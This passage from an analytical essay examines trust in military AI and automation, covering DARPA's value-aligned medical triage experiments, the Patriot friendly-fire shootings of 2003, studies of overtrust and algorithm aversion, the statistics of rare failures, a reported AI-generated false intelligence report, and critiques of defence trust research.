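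The best model, a version of Llama 2, chose the intended option 83 per cent of the time when the target was high and 86 per cent when it was low. Without instructions, it did so about half the time. Another model, Falcon, did not reliably improve with instructions. These models are now old, and the scenarios had intentionally obvious labels. The experiment showed that a language model can follow a stated preference, but it did not test the model's medical knowledge.

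*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a later method from Kitware, one of the companies that build the programme's AIs. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a formula picks the option whose rating is closest to the user's score.

Kitware (2025) illustrates this with a lone Army medic who has two patients. An AI with no instructions about priorities treats patient A first, because his abdominal wound needs more immediate attention. An AI told to give moral judgement a high weight treats patient B first, because patient A has deliberately harmed other people.

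Suppose two medics, a sergeant and a corporal, use the later method on this case. The sergeant scores 0.8 out of 1 for merit focus and the corporal 0.2. The ratings below are invented.

| Option | Merit rating | Distance from the sergeant (0.8) | Distance from the corporal (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patient A first | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Treat patient B first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The AI recommends patient B to the sergeant and patient A to the corporal, although the patients' wounds are the same in both cases. The subtraction has no term for urgency, so urgency affects the result only if the language model's ratings reflect it or the designers add it as another attribute. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded soldier before another. If patient A is an enemy soldier with the more urgent wound, the AI is recommending that the sergeant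 breach the convention.

### What the American experiments found

In an early study, Cohn and colleagues had 32 people, including military medics, nurses and emergency doctors, judge decisions by AIs with different priorities. How closely an AI's priorities matched a participant's own did not significantly predict trust, whether the priority was quantity or quality of life.

For the next study, the researchers gave participants estimates of how severe the injuries were, showed them the options each AI had rejected, cut each scenario to six decisions and retrained the AIs. Alignment now predicted trust and delegation for quantity of life, but not for quality of life. Cohn and colleagues then developed a new way to score people's attributes. When they applied it to the same data, alignment predicted both outcomes for both attributes. The new scoring may well be better, but looking for a better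 method after a disappointing result makes a chance finding more likely, so the result for quality of life needs to be confirmed with new participants.

McVay and colleagues' undated slides give the clearest results from military personnel. The researchers recruited 75 people, including 52 combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and reported results for 64. Participants rated their trust in an aligned AI, a misaligned AI and a baseline AI with no instructions about priorities.

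| Measure | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and alignment on one attribute | 189 ratings from 63 people | r = 0.22 |
| Trust and alignment on several attributes | 256 ratings from 64 people | r = 0.23 |
| Choice between the aligned and baseline AIs | Forced choices | Participants chose the aligned AI 85% of the time |

The correlations are small, since alignment accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. The 85 per cent looks much more impressive, partly because a medic who is forced to choose will pick the aligned AI every time, even if they trust it only slightly more than the baseline.

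The forced choice also gave people no option to keep the decision themselves. A medic who would never let an AI choose her patients still had to pick one of the two, so the figure shows which AI people preferred, not how many were willing to delegate. Turek had planned to include a human professional's decisions in the blind comparison, according to I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*, but McVay and colleagues' slides report no results for a human professional.

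Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, also found an effect in a pilot study of 263 civilians without medical training, recruited through Reddit and a website for paid online tasks. Participants made triage choices, then saw a decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. When the decision-maker made the same choice, the odds of a higher trust rating were multiplied by 1.87, which would turn a 50 per cent chance into about 65 per cent. However, part of the survey asked whether the decision-maker's approach matched the participant's own, and agreement would raise scores on that question even if it had no effect on trust.

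Smith and colleagues also varied whether participants could see an explanation of the decision. Among people who disagreed with the AI, the odds of a higher rating were 36% lower with no explanation than with one available behind a button. Among those who agreed, the odds were about 10% lower. These estimates suggest that explanations had more effect on people who disagreed, although Smith and colleagues concluded that they had the most effect on people who already agreed. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish which group explanations affected more.

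### The British trials

In October 2025, Dstl ran trials with the programme's tools at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Dstl published the government's account, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, in March 2026. Members of 16 Medical Regiment took part, according to ParaData, a website about Britain's airborne forces.

Researchers measured participants' merit focus, affiliation focus, and priorities on quality and quantity of life, first in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. They asked, for example, whether a medic would treat an injured attacker or a victim first, and whether she would favour someone from a similar military background when the injuries were comparable. An AI then played a lead medic whose priorities matched the participant's or conflicted with them. Participants reviewed the AI's decisions and said whether they would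 trust it enough to delegate to it.

Dstl's account does not give any results or the number of participants, and the results do not appear to have been published by early October 2026. The trials therefore show how Britain is studying the question but do not yet provide evidence to answer it.

Dstl told participants only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Cohn and colleagues also hid whether a person or an AI had made the decisions. Hiding this is a good way to isolate the effect of shared priorities. If participants had known they were judging an AI, those who dislike AI might have refused to delegate regardless of its decisions, and those impressed by AI might have delegated too easily.

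But a medic in the field would know that she was handing decisions about her patients to a machine, which could make her more or less willing to do it. Smith and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bigman and Gray in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and a 2022 study by Candrian and Scherer in which people delegated more readily to an AI. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, people more often credited computer programs than humans with being free from bias. Researchers could test this effect by showing all participants the same decisions and telling only half the participants that an AI had made them.

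As in the laboratory studies of robots, no life depended on what participants chose.

### Shared priorities and medical skill

Shared priorities are a good reason to choose one decision-maker over another when the choice depends on values. A medic who thinks it wrong to favour her own unit has reason to avoid an AI that does so, but she can't judge from its priorities whether it can recognise internal bleeding. Agreement with an experienced medic about a diagnosis would be some evidence of an AI's skill, but these scenarios concern priorities on which skilled medics differ.

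*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a person deciding whether to delegate to an AI should weigh its values against how accurate its beliefs are and what it can do. Suppose a medic faces 100 decisions, 20 that depend on her priorities and 80 with a medically right answer.

| | Choices she would want (of 20) | Medically right decisions (of 80) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
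| Aligned AI with weaker medical skills | 18 | 60 | 78 |
| Less aligned AI with stronger medical skills | 10 | 76 | 86 |

By her own standards, she should delegate to the more skilled AI. But if an experiment shows her only the 20 decisions about priorities, she will probably choose the one whose priorities match hers.

The researchers have partly answered this objection. McVay and colleagues describe their aim as AI "beyond competence", which implies that alignment should add to medical skill rather than replace it. Cohn and colleagues' language model also drew on official triage guidance. But they measure trustworthiness by the alignment score, so an AI that shared all of a medic's prejudices would count as highly trustworthy even if it misdiagnosed many patients.

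Cohn and colleagues warn that personalised AI could amplify a user's biases, for example by giving severely disabled patients lower priority because the user cares strongly about quality of life. A medic with this bias might affect a dozen patients in a day, but an AI using her profile could affect hundreds. When many medics decide independently, their biases may partly cancel out, which can't happen if every decision follows one person's profile.

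Dstl hopes that greater confidence in delegating will let medics triage larger groups faster, guided by an experienced medic's principles. Many users would then share one profile, and the American results suggest that those with different priorities would trust the AI less. Giving each medic a personal profile avoids this, but would make a patient's place in the queue depend on which medic was on duty.

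The stakes are higher if nobody checks the AI's decisions. According to Kitware, the programme's second phase began in April 2025 and aims to delegate decisions in medicine and cyber security to AI, with no person overseeing each one. Smith and colleagues argue that some decisions must be made within seconds, too fast for human oversight. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports concerns that military triage AI might fail in unfamiliar situations and that moral responsibility would be unclear if its decisions led to a death. DARPA brought in a University of Maryland laboratory and IDA, which developed the TOAST questionnaire, to work on policy, ethics and law (DARPA, 2023).

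Cohn and colleagues propose that personalised AI should add to official medical standards without overriding them. One way would be to use a medic's profile only when patients' medical needs are about equal. In Kitware's example, the AI would then give the sergeant and the corporal the same recommendation, to treat patient A first, because A's wound is more urgent. But the more often medical need decides the order, the less often the AI can reflect its user's priorities, and the experiments do not show whether medics would still prefer it.

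## When people rely on machines that are wrong

No patient's life was at stake when medics in the triage experiments delegated to a bad AI, but three airmen died in 2003 because American crews relied on Patriot air defence systems that had wrongly classified friendly aircraft as missiles. Official inquiries into the shootings make it possible to roughly separate misplaced trust from the other causes.

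### The Patriot shootings of 2003

A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar. Its software compares each track's speed, height and path with stored rules, shows the track as a symbol on the operators' screens, and can either recommend firing or fire by itself.

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004 as *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. They give this sequence:

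1. The Tornado's descent matched the software's rules for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions.
2. The operators' screen showed the symbol for such a missile, coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent an electronic identification request, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. It got no answer.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence and killed both men in the Tornado.

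The crew had few other ways to check. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the symbol had been right.

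On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that crews had kept their launchers on standby as a safeguard since the Tornado's loss. When the missile track appeared, an officer ordered a battery to make its launchers ready. Nobody ordered it to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched at once. On this account, part of the soldiers' mistake was misjudging what the machine would do next, as distinct from accepting its classification too easily.

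In 2005 a Defense Science Board task force published its own review, *Patriot System Performance*. The table combines its findings with those of the British board.

| Cause | What the inquiries found |
|---|---|
| Classification rules | The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world and not just those Iraq might have |
| Identification equipment | The Tornado's equipment had probably lost power, and the battery lacked the codes for one identification mode. Electronic identification performed poorly elsewhere in the war too |
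| Communications | The battery that shot down the Tornado lacked a full picture of the airspace, and air defence systems in general shared too little information |
| Training | The Tornado's attackers had practised against generic threats, but not on recognising false alarms |
| Firing rules | The rules for self-defence did not reliably protect a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified |
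| Automation | The system worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software |

Only the last row is directly about trust. The crew that shot down the Tornado does not fit the definition of automation bias neatly, because it had one other piece of evidence, the unanswered identification request. That evidence was weak, since a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would not answer either. If the Tornado's equipment had worked, or the classification rules had been tighter, the same trust in the software would probably have done no harm. But once everything else had failed, the crew's trust left the two airmen with little protection.

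The Army had also trained its crews for a different war. The task force noted that Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Suppose the software wrongly classified one friendly flight in 5,000 as a missile. It would classify about 99.98 per cent of friendly flights correctly, but it would also produce about eight false missile alarms alongside nine real ones, so only about half of its alarms would be correct. With 900 enemy missiles and the same number of friendly flights, 99 per cent of alarms would be correct. An operator whose trust was well calibrated for the heavy attack would badly overtrust the same software in Iraq.

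John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, criticised the training more broadly in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He argued that crews practised fixed drills when they needed to develop the judgement to supervise an automated system. Drills teach operators which button to press when a symbol appears, but protecting the Tornado's crew required someone in the battery to question whether the symbol made sense.

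A US cruiser made a similar mistake in the Red Sea in 2024. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes an investigation that found the ship fired at two friendly jets within about a minute, hitting one and missing the other. A legal officer elsewhere in the strike group had noticed "blue tracks", the usual marking for friendly forces, on a contact that others were treating as an incoming missile. The strike group therefore had evidence against the classification, but the similarity to Patriot does not by itself show that the cruiser's crew trusted a machine too much.

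### How often people follow wrong advice

Inquiries examine the cases that ended badly, so they can't show how often people accept a machine's mistakes. Experimenters can measure this by deliberately causing a machine to make them.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested trust in unreliable AI advice using simulated decisions to kill. They first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage done by a drone strike, and asked them to treat the task as real. Participants then saw a rapid series of pictures, each with a symbol marking it as an enemy or not. One picture reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it showed an enemy and whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their minds.

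When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification about 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment, with students in a laboratory, and about 67 per cent of the time in the second, which ran online. According to the University of California, Merced, where Holbrook works, participants' first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time and their final choices about 50 per cent, roughly what they would have scored by guessing. More of the reversals must therefore have replaced a right answer with a wrong one than corrected a mistake.

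Participants knew that the robot could be wrong, but they never learned whether a decision had been correct, and they could not look at the symbol again. Someone in that position has to guess which of the two is the better witness. If a participant is right 70 per cent of the time and believes the same of the robot, a disagreement leaves the odds even, assuming that their mistakes are independent. If she believes that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, the chance that it is right when they disagree is

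(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63,

so changing her answer is the better bet. Her error would be in what she believes about the robot, for which she has no evidence. This makes the experiment a good demonstration of overtrust, but a weaker one of automation bias, because there was nothing to check the robot's advice against.

Like the participants in the experiment, the Patriot crews had a brief display, little time and few ways to check what they saw. But trained soldiers have usually seen their equipment work many times, have rules about when to fire, and answer to other people for what they do. The experiment also tested memory for symbols, whereas soldiers identify targets using movement, location and reports from others.

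People may follow a faulty robot even after they have seen it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide participants to a meeting room. For half of them, it went to the wrong room first. While each participant filled in a form alone, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. The robot then stood outside the room and pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door the participant had come in by.

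All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room partly blocked by furniture, and most of the six participants still did not leave the way they had come in.

People in the main experiment had some reason to follow the robot. It was pointing to a real exit, and they may reasonably have assumed that a building's emergency robot knew about exits they had not seen. Some may also have guessed that the fire was part of the experiment. The behaviour in the follow-up is harder to justify, but only six people took part. In similar evacuations that the same researchers had earlier run on a computer, people were much less willing to follow a robot that had made a mistake. Something about the physical emergency, perhaps its urgency or the robot's apparent authority, seems to have made people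 disregard what they had seen the robot do.

Soldiers train to act under stress and often rehearse leaving buildings, so they might follow a robot less readily than civilians do. But armies also train them to follow procedures and trust issued equipment, and a robot with an official job may carry even more authority on a base than in an office. An experiment on civilians can't show whether soldiers would follow more or less readily. One of the researchers, Alan Wagner, also worked on Holbrook's study, so the two findings don't come from entirely separate groups.

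### Whether experience protects people

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested a much larger and more varied group of people. Their 9,000 adults came from samples meant to represent the public in nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, Britain and the United States. Participants had to identify aircraft, a task closer to the Patriot operators' work than an evacuation is. After answering, some saw advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer.

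People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which then levelled off among people who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Task difficulty, self-confidence and descriptions of the adviser as highly competent also affected whether people switched.

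If knowledge causes this pattern, a short course on AI could make a wary recruit too trusting, and an army would have to teach more than the basics. But the survey compared different people at one time rather than following the same people as they learned. People who know a lot about AI may also differ in education or age, which could explain part of the curve. Horowitz and Kahn also measured general background in AI rather than knowledge of a particular system, and a Patriot operator may know that system very well but know little about machine learning.

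Professionals also make these mistakes with equipment they know. In *Automation Bias* (1998), a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, experienced airline pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. They shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire, and many later remembered signs of fire that had not been there. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. These findings are stronger evidence about soldiers than the students' behaviour, because pilots, like soldiers, have checklists, responsibility and long practice.

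More recent defence experiments had less alarming results. In both Scielzo and Lin's F-16 simulator and Kox's ambush game, people trusted the machine less when it gave bad advice, but they were told that the advice had been wrong. Neither study repeated the killing or evacuation experiments with soldiers, which would test more directly whether those results apply to soldiers.

### People also reject machines that are right

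Some of the best evidence of undertrust comes from tasks that resemble military work. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma, with help from an automated detector. The students expected the detector to be good, but after they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

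Explaining to the students why the detector might make mistakes restored their trust in it, and they relied on it more. But the explanation had this effect even when the trust was unwarranted, so a remedy for undertrust produced overtrust. A robot's apologies have the same problem.

Undertrust can also contribute to friendly fire. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied a simulated identification device for a rifle. A soldier aims the device at somebody, and it returns either "friend" or "unknown". "Unknown" is ambiguous, like the Tornado's silence, because it covers both enemies and friends whose equipment has failed. Participants who knew how often "unknown" meant an enemy relied on it more appropriately than those who had to work this out themselves.

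Outside the military, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less likely to choose it afterwards, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. People forgave the human's mistakes more easily. Soldiers have been similarly reluctant. The crews at Fort Carson avoided much of their vehicles' automation, and the senior officers Lushenko surveyed said they were sceptical of imprecise systems.

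People's trust in machines may depend on the situation, which would explain why these results differ from Robinette's. Students looking at photographs were in no hurry, could see the evidence for themselves, and could ignore the detector. Someone in a smoky corridor has little time and may have no better plan. An operator might therefore reject a machine on a quiet day because of one memorable mistake, then follow it in an emergency when there is no time to think of an alternative. If so, training that only raises or only lowers trust would fix one of these errors and worsen the other.

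### Why experience cannot reveal a rare failure

Even an unbiased operator can't learn the rate of a rare failure from her own experience. Suppose a scout robot wrongly reports "clear" once in every 500 searches, at random. The chance that 100 searches in a row go well is (499/500)^100, or about 0.82, so about 82 out of 100 squad leaders who each use the robot 100 times will never see it fail.

| Searches by each leader | Leaders who see no failure |
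|---|---|
| 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 82% |
| 500 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 14% |
| 1,500 | 5% |

The other 18 leaders' experience is inaccurate too. Most of them see exactly one failure in 100 searches, which suggests a rate five times the true one. No leader can observe the true rate of 0.2 per cent in 100 searches, because even one failure makes the observed rate 1 per cent. Two equally sensible leaders in the same company may disagree about the same robot because one of them happened to see a failure.

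If leaders notice only half of the failures, the share who have noticed none after 100 searches rises to about 90 per cent.

Experience also discourages checking. If a leader sends two soldiers to check every "clear" report, they will find nothing wrong 499 times out of 500, and each check takes time and exposes them to danger. Skipping a check usually turns out well, which encourages her to skip the next one. She may be right to skip it when a wrong report would do little harm. But if a wrong report could kill her squad, one in 500 may be far too many, and she can't tell from a long run of successes when it will come.

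Testers can do better because they can run many more trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below p, they need enough trials that a machine with exactly that rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. The number of trials, n, has to satisfy

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p.

To support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 500, testers need about 1,500 trials without a single failure. If the robot fails, they need more trials to support the same claim. This is the reasoning behind the 275 million miles that Javorsek quoted for self-driving cars.

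An army could also pool its operators' experience. Fifty leaders with 100 searches each have 5,000 searches between them, with about ten expected failures. Each leader could use a shared log to estimate the true failure rate fairly closely, provided that people recognise and report the failures. This would be more useful than telling a leader to trust her own judgement, which is based on too few searches.

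The tests and the log provide little evidence about conditions they barely cover. If only 15 of the 1,500 successful trials took place in smoke, the failure rate in smoke is probably below about 18 per cent, but the trials can't narrow it further. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but they may come in groups, because whatever fooled the robot in one building can also be present next door.

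A Patriot crew could have practised against a thousand simulated missiles and seen the software classify every one correctly. They would still have learned nothing about how it classified a friendly aircraft descending towards them with broken identification equipment.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN investigation (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report contained an AI's false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to act on it.

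The machine in this case was a chatbot on an analyst's computer, not a robot or a weapon. According to CNN's sources, cited in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, the analyst worked for a special operations command and used the chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other.

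Four sources told CNN the military moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were getting ready to board it, with aircraft already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely and discovered the mistake and that AI had helped produce the report.

Accounts of CNN's investigation differ on what the analyst did. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed the chatbot both the classified and the public material, whereas Hindustan Times says the chatbot combined them. The difference matters for judging who chose the evidence, and so how much of the error began with the machine. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

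The sources were anonymous, and the claim that the report "almost started a war" was one source's judgement. The Defense Department would not confirm or deny the incident. An official told The Daily Beast, in *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

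If the account is right, the analyst's behaviour looks more like automation bias than the Patriot crew's behaviour in shooting down the Tornado. The crew had about a minute to act and little other information to check. The published accounts do not suggest that the analyst had only seconds, and the ship's manifest was available to compare with the chatbot's conclusion. The accounts do not establish whether the analyst made that comparison and misread it, or never made it. Intelligence officials told CNN that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, which may have made a check less likely. Several sources also had the impression that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*.

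The officers who received the report could not adjust their trust in the chatbot because they did not know anyone had used one. The standard format made the chatbot's answer look as credible as ordinary intelligence. Using AI again to write the report added no evidence about the cargo, but a reader might have taken the polished document as a sign that somebody had examined the claim carefully.

A person caught the error, which is evidence that human checks can work when there is time for them. But the check came after aircraft had taken off, and CNN's sources said the government has no single standard for verifying what AI tools produce. A label on the report saying that its central claim came from a chatbot could have prompted the same check days earlier. The label would be most useful if it also pointed readers to the manifest, so they could check the claim against it.

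## Does trust research make people accept risky machines?

The US Army trained Patriot crews to trust their software, and the analyst in CNN's account seems to have believed a chatbot too readily. Critics therefore ask why armed forces pay for research that might lead people to trust machines even more. Some suspect the research is really meant to make soldiers and the public accept dangerous machines. Others object that it leaves out questions such as whom armed forces will use the machines against. Still others object to the idea of trusting a machine at all.

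### The Air Force's 2015 contract

In 2015 the US Air Force advertised a research contract called "Trust in Autonomy for Human Machine Teaming", which it expected to cost $7.5 million. According to Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots*, the Air Force wanted to take the "socio-emotional elements" of trust between people and "inject them into human-robot teams". It said this would help people and machines develop "shared awareness and shared intent".

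A squad leader relies on her corporal partly because he has looked after her soldiers before and would be ashamed to let them down. A robot can copy his friendly voice but feels no shame. If the voice makes her feel the same way about the robot, she will trust it more without learning anything about how well its camera works.

Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, objected that machines have no awareness or intentions to share. He also said that "people need to trust machines less" and wanted the armed forces to study how people can keep deliberate control of machines, particularly weapons.

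Heather Roff, who studies ethics and military technology, used the Patriot shootings to illustrate automation bias. She described operators who did nothing when a screen warned them that the system would fire unless they acted. Her description is closer to Scharre's account of the Hornet shooting than to the Tornado case, in which the British board found that the crew decided to fire.

Daryl Mayer, an Air Force spokesman, replied that the research sought "appropriate" trust rather than simply more trust, and studied when people do and don't use technology appropriately. If so, the Air Force and Sharkey wanted some of the same research. But emotional bonds are an odd way to produce appropriate trust, because they can form whether or not a machine works well. In one study mentioned by Scientific American, some soldiers became so attached to their bomb-disposal robots that they insisted on getting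 the same robot back after a repair.

The philosopher Peter Asaro raised a related problem with household robots. If a cleaning robot recommends a particular stain remover, its owner can't tell whether the product is the best one or the robot's manufacturer has a deal with the company that makes it. An army that wants soldiers to use its robots could similarly give the robots a persuasive manner. But some social signals are useful, so the wording of the contract can't settle the dispute. The answer depends on what researchers count as success.

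### What the programmes count as success

One way to test Mayer's reply is to ask whether a programme's results could show that people trusted good machines more and bad machines less. The table shows how the main programmes fare on this test. The last row covers the Pentagon centre for which Mezzacappa and colleagues developed their soldier questionnaire.

| Programme | Stated aim | What the published work measured | Could it show better calibration? |
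|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force trust research, 2015 | "Appropriate" trust | The spokesman named no measure | Unclear |
| Army Research Laboratory, transparent displays | Trust that matches performance | How often people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice | Yes |
| DARPA, Air Combat Evolution contest | "Increasing trust in AI" | Which AI won simulated dogfights | No |
| DARPA, Air Combat Evolution attention system | Better division of pilots' attention | Higher trust, with no reported change in the AI's reliability | No |
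| DARPA, In the Moment | Willingness to delegate | Trust in AIs with similar or different priorities | For priorities, but not for medical skill |
| TNO, trust repair | Trust the machine deserves | Recovery of trust after a mistake | No |
| Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation | Calibrated trust | Soldiers' answers and behaviour with new weapons | Planned, but the drones broke |

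Most of the stated aims support Mayer. Only the manager of Air Combat Evolution openly set out to raise trust, while SoarTech, which worked on the same programme, said it wanted trust to match the AI's abilities. But several of the experiments could show only that trust went up. Researchers may want calibrated trust and still publish such a result, because comparing good machines with bad ones takes more work. An official who wants to field a machine can then cite the rise in trust as good news.

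People who write about the research sometimes make acceptance the goal more openly. In *Trust in AI*, Balis and O'Neill (2022) describe an "acceptance challenge" for military AI and call trust essential to its effective adoption. But they also want an "appropriate level of trust", and commanders who know enough about AI to challenge it. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published their study, which builds on earlier work by the defence technology company QinetiQ.

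King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) describes trust among the armed forces as "underdeveloped" and discusses how to close "trust gaps". Calling low trust a gap assumes the machines deserve more trust. The trade publication Defence Online, in *Trust in the 'Second Machine-Age'*, recommends design features and more human-like machines to achieve "a greater degree of trust".

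None of these three publications comes from a defence laboratory, so they show how others use the idea of trust, not what the laboratories want. The criticism that trust research aims at acceptance is therefore true of some programmes and much of the surrounding discussion, but not of the Army's work on transparent displays.

### What talk of trust leaves out

Troath (2024), in *Trusting technology to wage war*, analysed American, British and Australian defence documents and concluded that the language of trust helps armed forces develop and adopt autonomous systems. In her view, it shifts attention from political questions about whom a machine will be used against, and for what purpose, to how to build a trustworthy one. This argument could be right even if every laboratory sought perfect calibration.

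She builds on the work of Maja Zehfuss, who argued that talk of ethics has helped to legitimise war rather than restrain it. These are some of Troath's examples:

- The US Department of Defense wrote in its strategy for responsible AI that trust "enables rapid adoption and operationalization of new technology". A US naval advisory committee thought adversaries would probably tolerate less trust in their autonomous systems than Americans would.
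- Britain's Ministry of Defence wanted to make sure that ethical issues and questions of trust "do not impede our legitimate responsible and ethical development of AI". It also wrote that it must be ethical "and be seen to be ethical".
- The Royal Australian Navy wrote that it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities", as if their trustworthiness were already certain. Kate Devitt, a former chief scientist of Australia's research centre for trusted autonomous systems, said the country should be "a strong, powerful, terrifying goodie".

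Across the documents, Troath finds that the writers assume trustworthy machines are coming, treat "trusted" and "ethical" as nearly the same thing, and contrast their own careful country with an adversary that doesn't care. The British example is her strongest evidence, because the ministry describes ethical questions as possible obstacles to a programme it has already decided to pursue.

Her method limits some of these conclusions. She searched the public documents on robotics and AI, then concentrated on those that used the language of trust, particularly alongside ethics, so trust and ethics are more likely to appear together in her sample. She also notes that the US Air Force and Navy wrote about appropriate levels of trust, so the documents don't all treat more trust as better.

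A study of wording can establish what armed forces say, assume and leave out, but not whether their words changed anyone's mind or any decision. Troath acknowledges that she did not examine effects on military practice or on audiences. A strategy for buying robots may also say little about targets because other documents cover them.

The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new version envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a person initiates them in current practice. A summary by the Russian site Mail.ru adds that the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

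Officials therefore do write about how AI should take part in targeting, but the newest public version dates from 2018. This supports Troath's concern that the public debate is missing something important, though secrecy explains the gap more simply than the language of trust does. Targeting doctrine also covers how to attack, while political leaders decide which wars to fight.

In *Reconciling Trust and Control*, McFarland found that states discussing the regulation of autonomous weapons at the UN talk mostly about human control, and that the idea of relying on trust is "almost absent". Troath did find references to trust in submissions to these talks, but a government can mention trust while still insisting on control. If governments mostly argue about control, the language of trust can't have displaced much of the debate there.

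Researchers could test Troath's claim directly by describing the same armed drone to two groups, calling it "trusted and ethical" for only one, and asking everyone what they would want to know before their country bought it. If that group asked about targets less often, the wording would be displacing those questions. King's College London reports that public opposition to autonomous systems falls significantly when the description gives some context and avoids framing their use as a matter of life and death. Wording can therefore change opinions, although this result doesn't isolate the effect of the word "trust".

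### Whether soldiers can trust an autonomous weapon

Roff made a more philosophical argument with David Danks, then at Carnegie Mellon University. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, distinguish between trusting something because it is predictable and trusting someone because you understand their values, beliefs and dispositions. *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, a set of slides by the same pair, calls these "thin" and "thick" trust. Their argument goes like this:

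1. Soldiers need only thin trust in ordinary equipment. A rifle has to fire when somebody pulls the trigger, and nobody needs to know its reasons.
2. Soldiers need thick trust in each other, because training can't cover every situation. If a squad leader knows what her corporal cares about, she can guess what he will do in a new one.
3. An autonomous weapon adapts to new situations, so it won't be as predictable as a rifle.
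4. Soldiers therefore need something like thick trust in it, but the way armed forces buy weapons and train people gives them no chance to develop it.

The conclusion is that more autonomy leads to less trust, at least for weapons of the near future. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. Whoever gives the order may not know whom the robot will classify as hostile. He adds that commanders have a strong reason to avoid such a weapon because they will be responsible if it goes wrong.

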